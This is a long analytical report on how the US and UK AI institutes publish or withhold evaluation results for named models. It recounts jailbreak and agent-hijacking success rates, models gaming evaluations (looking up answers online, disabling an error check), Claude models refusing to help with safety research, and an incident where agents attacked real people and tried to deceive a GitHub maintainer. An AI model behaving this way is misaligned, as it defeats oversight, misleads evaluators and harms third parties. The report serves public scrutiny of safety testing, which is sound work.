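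Experts from the NSA and CISA helped the Americans by reading the transcripts of the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 puzzles, compared with 14 for the best of the other models. A puzzle counted as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts. The average success rate of a single attempt was 35% for o1 and 30% for the next-best model. o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the comparison models had solved.

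Otherwise o1 did no better than the older models. In the British software engineering tests it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 67% for the best comparison model. That result is unflattering to OpenAI, but nothing in the report is as damaging as the jailbreak results for Claude.

The o1 documents also contain an apparent mistake, which outsiders can spot because the institutes published so much detail. US AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, reports that o1 solved 36% of the British apprentice-level puzzles and the best comparison model solved 46%. The technical report gives 46% for both. Claude's score in the November summary was also 36%, so someone may have copied the wrong number. The error remained after an edit of the page in February 2025.

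Critics could also use the published results to draw conclusions that the institutes had avoided by reporting only what they measured. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote that the Claude results revealed "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards.

CAISI has almost certainly not published a pre-deployment report under its new name. The o1 report is the most recent one in a NIST listing of the centre's news that runs into the spring of 2026. The listing is incomplete, since it omits CAISI's announcement of new agreements that May, but a report on a leading American product would have been big news. In late November 2026 the centre's home page on the NIST site featured the GLM-5.2 assessment and a research post from 2025. AISI, by contrast, published posts in 2026 about named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and listed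 several of them under the models' names.

### Where the figure of "more than 40" comes from

CAISI has tested far more American models than it has reported on. The usual evidence is one sentence in a NIST press release of May 5, 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST explained that CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to test models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research, and then said that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some on models that were still unreleased.

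NIST gave no list and no breakdown by developer or year. It didn't say whether the number included tests from before the 2025 renaming, or whether testing one model for hacking and for biology counted once or twice. News reports made the figure sound more definite. A day later, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) gave it as "more than 40 model assessments". Readers could easily take that to mean 40 different models, which NIST hadn't claimed.

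The word "such" most naturally refers to evaluations under the agreements. That would exclude the Chinese models, whose weights CAISI could download without an agreement. On this reading, the public has seen reports on two of more than 40 evaluations. If the Chinese models do count, the total rises to five, because CAISI had published three reports on them by then. Either way, more than 35 evaluations had no published report.

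The centre's 35 unpublished tests did not necessarily reveal serious problems. Some must have been small, and some were on models that nobody outside the developer could use, so the public had less need of a report. According to NIST, developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements also allow for tests in classified settings. A jailbreak rate for a model without safeguards would mean nothing to a customer. However, NIST lists the agreements' purposes as sharing information, improving products voluntarily and making sure that the government understands AI capabilities and international competition, but informing the public is not among them.

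SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part in pre-release testing. It named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta.

### What CAISI has published in its own name

Outside the reports on Chinese models, CAISI has said little about American ones, but it has sometimes named them.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports the harshest result, from tests first tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers chose this model because it was one of the best at resisting hijacking in earlier tests. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases. American and British testers then designed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on other tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in the simulated travel,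 messaging and banking environments.

In another experiment, the testers took five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. After 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every task had had a 57% chance each time, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, so the model must have resisted some tasks much more reliably than others. The average doesn't show these differences, which a company would most want to know about, so the testers recommended reporting each task separately.

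This is an adverse finding about a named American model, and the page credits it to CAISI staff. But NIST first published it on January 17, 2025, almost five months before Lutnick announced the name CAISI, and updated the page that December. A reader who overlooks the dates could easily take it as evidence of how CAISI treats American products today.

US AISI also named an American model in a pilot exercise in late 2024, when it joined AISI and Singapore's AI safety institute in testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The three used public benchmarks, including one that covers fourteen languages, and acknowledged that some had probably become too easy to separate good models from better ones. The purpose was to practise running tests together, and the results reveal little about Llama.

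The most substantial publication since the renaming concerns cheating. In late 2025 CAISI's researchers built an AI tool to search the transcripts of old tests for cases where a model had reached the right answer in a way the testers hadn't intended. They checked the successful cases by hand. CAISI named the models in the full account. On Cybench, the researchers found three cases of GPT-5 looking up the solution on the internet and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so. In a software repair test, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the automatic checks on five tasks with changes that wouldn't have fixed the real fault. In one, it disabled the line of code that was reporting the error.

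CVE-Bench had the most cheating. In this benchmark, a model has to attack a server through a specified weakness, and software checks whether the attack had the required effect. GPT-4o was supposed to use the weakness to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an unending stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the software counted this as a success. Opus 4, o1, o3 and o4-mini also found ways around the intended weakness.

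CAISI didn't find DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models using online solutions on Cybench. They may have lacked the ability, because an agent has to be fairly skilled to cheat in this way, and CAISI described GPT-5 and o3 as more capable agents. Every model it checked, including the Chinese ones, had tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, but none guessed correctly.

The findings also bear on the comparison with DeepSeek, in which GPT-5 led V3.1 on Cybench by more than 33 percentage points. Each of the 40 puzzles is worth 2.5 points, so the three cases CAISI caught could have added at most 7.5 points to GPT-5's score, even if all of them came from the runs used in that comparison. The tool may have missed some cases, but there would have to be many more to erase GPT-5's lead.

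These findings are only mildly adverse for OpenAI and Anthropic, and CAISI's own instructions were partly to blame. The researchers cautioned that their charts showed what their tool had detected, and made no "absolute claim about the behavior of any model". They define cheating by whether the test still measures what it should, so a model can cheat without breaking a rule. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, they admitted that they hadn't told the models not to search for Cybench answers, or that an attack in CVE-Bench had to use the specified weakness.

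*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's short version of the work for CAISI's blog, leaves out the names of the models but links to a full account that includes them. Cheating produced a success in at least 4.8% of transcripts for CVE-Bench, and in at least 0.1% to 0.3% for each kind of cheating found on the other two benchmarks. These are minimum figures because the tool may have missed some cases.

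CAISI's post about a hacking competition went further in leaving out names. Gray Swan, a security company, had invited the public to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. According to the company's account, dated March 2026 in its *Latest News*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts. CAISI and AISI analysed the data with Gray Swan and several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that at least one attack had succeeded against every model and that the models "differed sharply" in how many attacks had succeeded. It added that such comparisons can tell users about the risks of models they might adopt, but it didn't say which models had done well or badly, so it was no help to a user choosing one. The only developer whose models it described as vulnerable was DeepSeek, in a reference to the September 2025 report.

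The post accompanied a research paper and described what the competition had taught evaluators about attacks. The post on cheating was similar. In both, CAISI wrote about how to test models and mentioned particular products only as examples, if at all, whereas the reports on Chinese models are about the products themselves.

### What developers write about the tests

Developers started mentioning the institutes in their own documents before the first joint report. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it wrote in its model card that AISI had tested "a near-final model" and shared the results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this account. Its writer guessed that AISI had had only the most limited access, because Anthropic would have mentioned fuller access. That may have been correct, but AISI's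 publication list has no report on the test to check it against.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* announced the joint testing of the upgraded model with the words "as part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". Six weeks later, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) used the same eleven words to introduce the institutes' tests of o1. OpenAI may have borrowed the phrase from Anthropic, or both companies may have got it from the institutes. Either way, it probably wasn't written to tell readers much about either model.

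OpenAI then stated that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report". The institutes published their own account of the same tests, so readers can compare the two accounts using the five questions from the first section.

| Question | OpenAI's system card | The institutes' joint report |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the model? | Yes | Yes, and the four it was compared with |
| Does it give methods and numbers? | No | Yes, with margins of error |
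| Does it include adverse findings? | None from the institutes | Some weak scores and technical faults, but no safeguards test |
| When did it appear? | December 5, 2024, with the model | December 18, 2024 |
| Whose words are they? | OpenAI's | The institutes' |

OpenAI was quick to mention the institutes' work in its card, but wrote only that they had tested "a version" of o1. The institutes later confirmed this and added that the version they tested was faulty and lacked some of the final protections.

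These are early examples, and practice may have changed. By September 2025, OpenAI was describing the relationship in more detail. In a statement reproduced on another site as *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), it said that CAISI had been evaluating its models for more than a year in hacking, chemistry, biology and other fields related to national security. The work had since expanded to the security of its products, including ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for a user. Customers could learn from the statement what the government had examined, but it doesn't include the results of the capability tests. (A later section covers what the institutes find in products and help to fix.) NIST's list of CAISI news includes a 2025 item on its collaboration with leading American developers, so the government did acknowledge the work, but the list has no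 accompanying technical report.

### Is the developer's account good enough?

The developer's account reaches the public first. Most people who read about a new model do so in the week of its release, and the institutes' reports came out two and four weeks later. But the institutes had given both companies their initial findings before release, so they could have published a page of provisional results in their own words on release day, alongside the developers' system cards. The delay came from their decision to publish long reports.

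A developer can also put a result in context, because it knows how the tested version differs from the one on sale and which filters will surround the product. A jailbreak rate reported alone can mislead people who don't know these things. With o1, however, the institutes explained the differences in some detail, and OpenAI left them out when it mentioned the tests.

The strongest argument against publishing every result is that developers might stop cooperating, since nobody can make them hand over an unreleased model, let alone one with its safeguards removed. CAISI accepts commercial secrecy as a reason for evaluators not to share transcripts, but it advises them to share other things that help outsiders trust the results, such as how they set up the test and how they checked for cheating. A developer could agree to that without revealing anything valuable about its model. Anthropic kept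 working with the institutes after they reported publicly in November 2024 that its safeguards were easy to get around, and SecureWorld reported in 2026 that the company had renegotiated its agreement with CAISI. One company's reaction to one report is weak evidence, but it is the best available on whether publication drives developers away.

The main objection to relying on developers is that they choose what to include. Without writing anything false, a company can report that the government tested its model and leave out a poor result or the caveats. The institutes wrote in both joint reports that their results were no indication that a model was safe to release. A line in a system card saying that two governments' experts tested the model gives the opposite impression, especially if the reader never sees the results. SecureWorld quoted Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck,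 who said that voluntary testing "signals responsibility and cooperation with government" and also increases demand for security products.

This objection is hard to prove. Catching a developer choosing favourable results requires comparing the institute's full findings with the developer's account, and for CAISI's tests that is possible only with the two models from 2024. For o1, OpenAI left out all the results, good and bad, which was unhelpful but not flattering selection. For the evaluations since then, outsiders have no CAISI report to compare with the developer's account, and without a list of the 40 or so tests they can't tell which developers have kept quiet about one.

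## When does the UK institute leave models unnamed?

AISI has also tested more models than it has reported on by name. In its two broadest surveys of frontier models, published in May 2024 and December 2025, it gave the results without naming the models.

### Five models named after colours

For its first technical post, AISI (2024) tested five language models from "major labs" and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It asked them more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions, and the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved simple hacking challenges meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Two could work as agents on short tasks, such as simple software problems, but couldn't plan longer ones.

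Each colour stood for the same model throughout, so readers could tell the models apart. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, three of the five matched human experts who had web search and up to an hour for the science questions. One did slightly worse, and another gave many incomplete or partly correct answers. Purple beat the experts on some topics, but readers had no way to find out which model it was.

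Basic jailbreaks worked on all five developers' models, and some models gave harmful answers even when nobody had tried to get around their safeguards. Names would have added little to the jailbreak finding, since it applied to all five, but they would have shown which models gave harmful answers without a jailbreak.

Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders didn't know the models' names or whether AISI had received the latest versions. But AISI said in *Our fourth progress report* that the models were publicly available, so it wasn't protecting unreleased products.

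### How the Trends Report presents its results

On December 18, 2025, AISI published a much larger survey, its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems and concentrates on models released between 2022 and October 2025. Until then, AISI had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gave transparency and better public understanding as the reasons for publishing.

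Several of AISI's charts, including the one that sums up the main capability results, show the frontier as a stepped line that marks the best score so far, with models in order of release. If three models released one after another scored 20%, 50% and 40%, the line would start at 20%, rise to 50% and stay there. The line can never fall, so a new model that scores below the previous best doesn't show on it.

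Some charts also show individual models as points. Symbols may mark a model as open-weight or as a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. AISI usually gave a model ten attempts at each task and averaged its success rates across tasks. The error bars show how uncertain that average is, and AISI warned readers not to make much of small differences.

AISI's policy on names is one sentence in the appendix: "We do not label specific models or companies." Where it had to tell them apart in charts, it used Model A and Model B, Provider 1 and Provider 2, and Providers A to F, with nothing to connect one set of labels to another.

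Developers with strong capability results were easier to identify from AISI's charts than those with weak safeguards. AISI plotted capability results by release date, and it reported that a model had completed an expert-level hacking task for the first time in the second quarter of 2025. Specialists could probably guess which model this was, because few companies release frontier models and they announce the dates. The jailbreaking charts contain much less identifying detail. In one, AISI describes the two systems only as released six months apart between 2024 and 2025.

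### What AISI found

The table shows the main changes over time. AISI uses "apprentice" to mean someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of malicious request to the same model.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved (third quarter of 2025) |
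| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved (mid-2025) |
| Simplified tasks an AI would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests | 10 minutes (Model A) | Over 7 hours (Model B) |

The length of hacking task that models could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling about every eight months. AISI considered eight months an upper bound, so the pace may have been faster. Longer attacks remained difficult. AISI reported on the first three stages of a nine-stage mock network, where models increasingly completed the first stage but seldom the second or third.

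In an AISI biology study, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). Models were also almost 90% better than PhD-level experts at advising on experiments that had gone wrong.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. For biological requests, jailbreaking Provider 1's model took 30 minutes and Provider 2's took about ten times as long. In one model, finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other kinds. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes.

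More capable models weren't much better protected. AISI compared six providers' models using attacks from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan, and capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI said this was because safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them and which of its products get the strongest protection. This criticizes some companies, but the public can't tell which.

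### How safeguards can improve on average but not for everyone

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. AISI itself claimed only that "certain" safeguards were improving. Its chart compares two leading systems, but AISI didn't say whether the same company made both.

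Readers would need the names of Models A and B to interpret the figure. If the models were successive products of one company, that company made its safeguards far stronger in six months. If different companies made them, some of the difference may have existed all along, because AISI found a tenfold gap between two companies' recent models.

To illustrate the wider problem with invented numbers, suppose AISI's experts attack two developers' products in two successive years and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak.

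| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Developer B | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average | 25 minutes | 5 hours 5 minutes |
| Best so far | 30 minutes | 10 hours |

A report could truthfully announce huge progress, because the average has risen twelvefold and the best result twentyfold, even though Developer B's safeguards now fail in half the time. If the report also gave the range, from 10 minutes to 10 hours, readers would know that at least one developer's safeguards were poor. But B's customers still wouldn't know that they were affected, and B would face no public pressure to improve.

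The best result is the one to track for hacking skill, because criminals will want the most capable model available. For safeguards, the one to track is the weakest result among models capable enough for the job, because criminals will choose whichever of those is easiest to jailbreak. AISI found that capability and resistance to jailbreaks are almost unrelated, which suggests that criminals often won't have to give up much skill to get weak safeguards. In the example, Developer B's 10 minutes is the result that matters to the public, and it has got worse.

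AISI gave this unevenness its own chart, and the government's press release acknowledged that protection "still varies across companies". Computer Weekly wrote that protection measures "vary wildly", but could not tell its readers, many of whom buy software professionally, which companies' products were less protected.

### AISI's reasons

AISI says it left out the names because it wanted to show trends and not "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". In its notes on how it presents the data, it doesn't mention commercial confidentiality or fairness between developers, though both may have played a part. A later section covers the confidentiality terms in access agreements.

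The technical notes contain a reasonable fairness argument for leaving models unnamed. AISI tested some models before their release, or with safeguards different from those on the public version. For some older models, it tested a later version than the one first released. A named score could therefore misrepresent the product on sale. But an institute can name a model and explain such differences, as AISI and its American partner did in their 2024 report on o1.

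Security is another possible reason. AISI withheld details of its most dangerous tests "to prevent misuse", but that explanation was about its methods, not the names of models. Naming the company whose model was broken in 30 minutes would help criminals choose a target, which is especially harmful if the company hasn't fixed the weakness. But AISI also wrote that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Criminals can try those on every major chatbot in an afternoon, while most customers never will, so in these cases anonymity mainly keeps the information from customers.

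AISI may also want to avoid seeming to certify products, since it isn't a regulator. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. But its two joint reports of 2024 named the models without certifying them.

AISI's other publications also show that it has no general rule against comparing named models. In November 2025, a month before the Trends Report, it published alignment results for three named Claude models. In July 2026 it compared open-weight and closed models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* could therefore report that GPT-5.6 Sol had done best on The Last Ones, the simulated attack also used to test Kimi K3, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Like the Trends Report, that comparison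 dealt with a trend, the shrinking gap between open and closed models. It needed names because a claim that GLM-5.2 is four months behind makes sense only if readers know which older model it matched.

AISI sometimes leaves models unnamed. Its publication list describes a 2026 study of multi-stage attacks as a test of "seven large language models", though a list of names would be out of place in such a short summary.

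In December 2026 AISI named some models and withheld the name of another in the same publication. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) studied how well other software can catch a misbehaving AI agent. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the report names models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but gives the newest one only a codename, DERWENT, and doesn't disclose its developer. The data came from pre-deployment testing, so the model probably wasn't public yet. Developers have a much stronger case for keeping an unreleased product secret than one that millions of people already use, and AISI protected that one product without hiding the rest.

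The day before, AISI had published a hacking result that named two OpenAI models, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. So by the end of 2026 AISI often named models, even in reports covering several companies. It had promised regular editions of the Trends Report, but its publication list showed no second one by late October 2026, so it isn't clear whether the next edition would also leave models unnamed.

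### Would AISI have published with names?

The best argument for anonymity is that AISI might otherwise have published no report. It had spent two years sharing its results mostly in private. It depends on companies for early access, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had complained about in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. A company that expected to come last in a public ranking might refuse the next safeguards test. Anonymity let AISI report that it had broken every system, and that one provider's safeguards took a tenth as much effort to break as another's, without embarrassing any company.

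This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. AISI hasn't said that any company made anonymity a condition. Anthropic went on cooperating after the 2024 report on Claude, though it might have been less willing if the report had ranked it below OpenAI. The argument is also weak for the five models of May 2024, which were already on the market. AISI would have risked some goodwill by naming them, but it could get access to them without the companies' help.

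Leaving models unnamed makes almost no difference to someone who wants to know how quickly AI is becoming useful to hackers, because the answer doesn't depend on which company got there first. But it makes the results nearly useless to buyers. A bank choosing an AI agent to read its customers' emails, for example, needs to know which product "Provider 2" is.

Gray Swan now publishes a tracker that buyers could use to compare named models. It scores them on 17 criteria, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, a Bulgarian news report from December 2026. One criterion is how often a model games a task, seeking a higher score without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Attacks that try to change a model's behaviour by planting instructions in a request succeeded 2.3% of the time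 against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Google's models are near opposite ends of the two lists, so even a table of results by developer would mislead buyers, who need results for each product and each kind of risk. Nvidia helped Gray Swan introduce 12 of the 17 tests, yet Nvidia's own model did worst in the attack results that Fakti.bg quotes. That one case is some evidence, but not proof, that companies will put up with bad publicity from their testers. But Gray Swan is a private company that also works with developers, so buyers would have good reason to want a government's figures as well.

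The missing names matter more to legislators than to general readers, but less than to buyers. The Trends Report says that safeguards differ greatly and that company effort explains most of the difference. That is a fair argument for setting a minimum standard, though the government said the report wasn't meant to make policy recommendations. But the report doesn't help a member of Parliament who wants to ask a particular company why its safeguards failed within half an hour, or to check whether it kept a promise to improve them. Officials can presumably learn the names, since AISI shares results within government.

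AISI could have told all these readers more, still without naming anyone, if it had given each developer one letter and used it in every chart and later edition. Readers could then have seen whether Models A and B came from the same company, and whether the provider whose safeguards failed in 30 minutes had improved a year later.

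## What has the UK institute published about named models?

For eleven months after the joint report on o1, no title or summary on AISI's publication list named a model the institute had tested. The table shows its main publications about particular models from November 2025, when this changed, until December 2026, apart from the joint report on Kimi K3.

| Published | Models under test | Main result | Kind of finding |
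|---|---|---|---|
| November 26, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | No confirmed sabotage of safety research, but frequent refusals to help with it | Mixed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Large improvement in long cyberattacks | Capability |
| April 30, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | About as good at hacking as Mythos Preview | Capability |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Four to seven months behind closed models | Capability |
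| August 4, 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Actions against real people during a test | Adverse |
| September 28, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations | Adverse |
| October 23, 2026 | Mythos 5 and seven others | Attacks continued despite evidence of harm | Adverse |
| December 1, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | Took over a well-defended mock network | Capability |

AISI tested at least two of these models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, before their release but published the results only afterwards. It published none of its adverse findings about American models before the models launched.

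### Alignment tests and hacking scores

In its alignment tests of November 2025, AISI examined whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. It tested two Claude models that were already on sale and an early version of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that month. Nexairi, a small website, summarised what seems to be a fuller version of the work, covering four models. AISI confirmed no case of sabotage. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research, giving reasons such as concern about its direction or about helping to train themselves. These refusals are a nuisance to researchers and unflattering to Anthropic, but the main result was good news for the company.

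In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" and let only selected partners use it. AISI published its own evaluation a week later, according to HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*. Mythos Preview wasn't much better than other recent models on single hacking tasks, and its main advantage was in long attacks with many steps. AISI concluded that the model, once it had access to the network, could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended company systems. AISI cautioned that its mock networks are easier targets than real ones.

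In July, AISI and CAISI reached almost the same practical conclusion about Kimi K3 as AISI had reached about Mythos Preview in April. Their report on Kimi K3 led with how far the model was behind the frontier, while AISI's summary of the Mythos Preview results led with improvement. Both descriptions were accurate, since Mythos Preview was at the frontier when it was tested and Kimi K3 was not.

The GPT-5.5 results appeared on April 30, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists the scores on AISI's expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. The gap between the top two is too small to mean much. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber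 capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that by May, Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten. Mythos Preview had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No model had done this when AISI published the GPT-5.5 results.

These posts were useful to people who defend networks. AISI also named four models side by side, which it had declined to do in the Trends Report four months earlier. But the posts did the developers little harm, because a government finding that a model is strikingly capable doesn't hurt a company that has just said the same. The main adverse finding from the April work was a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, which OpenAI then repaired (see the section on private remediation).

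### The two July reports

On July 21, 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some of the scores AISI had published could therefore be too high. The summary on its publication list doesn't name the models.

The other report, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is the institute's nearest equivalent to CAISI's series on Chinese models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each short hacking task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

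The results on The Last Ones were worse for the Chinese models. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4 Pro and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 on both tests but V4 Pro only on the short tasks. On the long attack, V4 Pro was more than seven months behind, which is closer to CAISI's estimate of eight. AISI treated the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

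AISI also reported that the Chinese models cost less. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other companies' services, so it may have paid different amounts.

The report's findings on the Chinese models' safeguards were less favourable. Refusals barely hindered the testers, and when V4 Pro did refuse a task, asking again a few times was usually enough. The report gives no comparable figure for the American models. AISI concentrates on open models for a fair reason: developers can't add filters to a model or withdraw it once anyone can download it.

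AISI called this its first public analysis of the gap. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but had kept those tests internal. So it has held back results about other models as well as its American partners' products.

### The August incident report

On August 4, two weeks after the cheating report, AISI disclosed a more serious problem in its *Incident Report*. AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own hacking tests. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. Agents went beyond the test in ten of those runs, and AISI counted 19 separate actions. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of runs for Mythos 5, which comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

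| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

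Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, compared with one run in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, though, because some agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left on the public internet. The other five models stayed in bounds, but AISI ran them only 44 times in total, or about nine times each if it divided the runs evenly. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an incident about one time in eight, so having no incidents in this test is only modest evidence of good behaviour. AISI didn't name these five models in its post.

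AISI accepted much of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In a number of runs it had set up the task wrongly, so the agent had reason to think it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system monitoring the runs live. It had judged the open internet an acceptable risk for earlier models and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered this soon enough. But the faulty set-up doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

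AISI disclosed the incident quickly. Its security staff noticed the activity on July 28, and the institute published its report a week later, after telling GitHub and contacting others who were affected. In 2024, it published its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model's release. However, this incident would have been hard to keep quiet, because the agents had left traces on a public website, GitHub was notifying users, and a member of the public had already examined the malicious code. AISI therefore had less choice about publishing than it has after an ordinary test. It could still have withheld the models' names, but it named the two that had misbehaved.

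Naming the models affected how the incident was reported. For example, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), published on a site for British civil servants, said beneath its headline that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had gone rogue. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected such incidents of being stunts to show off the new models' power. That is hard to believe here, because a government body's security team discovered the incident and most of the institute's explanation was about its own mistakes. But the suspicion has a basis. A story about an agent that won't give up makes it look capable to customers as well as dangerous, so one finding can both help and hurt its developer.

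### What the October follow-up added

On October 23, AISI published the further analysis it had promised. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why the model had carried on. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the real people it was targeting as part of the exercise. If that had been an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the model.

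The researchers took the record of the original run up to just before the attack. When an agent works for a long time, software condenses its earlier steps into a summary so that it can continue. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

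After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would do harm and was outside the rules, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. AISI described this as possible "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For instance, it took a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants.

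The follow-up extended the criticism to other products. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. They were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, but the researchers thought part of its improvement might come from recognising that it was being tested. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of models acting against their own answers in just three cases, all Anthropic models.

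These experiments restarted a model at the moment before it attacked, which selects for attacks, so the rates can't show how often it would reach that moment by itself. AISI partly dealt with this by running a separate test of 100 simulated scenarios on eight models, and again found other models making unsanctioned attacks. The researchers also pointed out that an instruction in a summary carries less weight than one from the user. Still, a model that correctly says an action would hurt someone and then takes it is a bad result for its developer under almost any reading.

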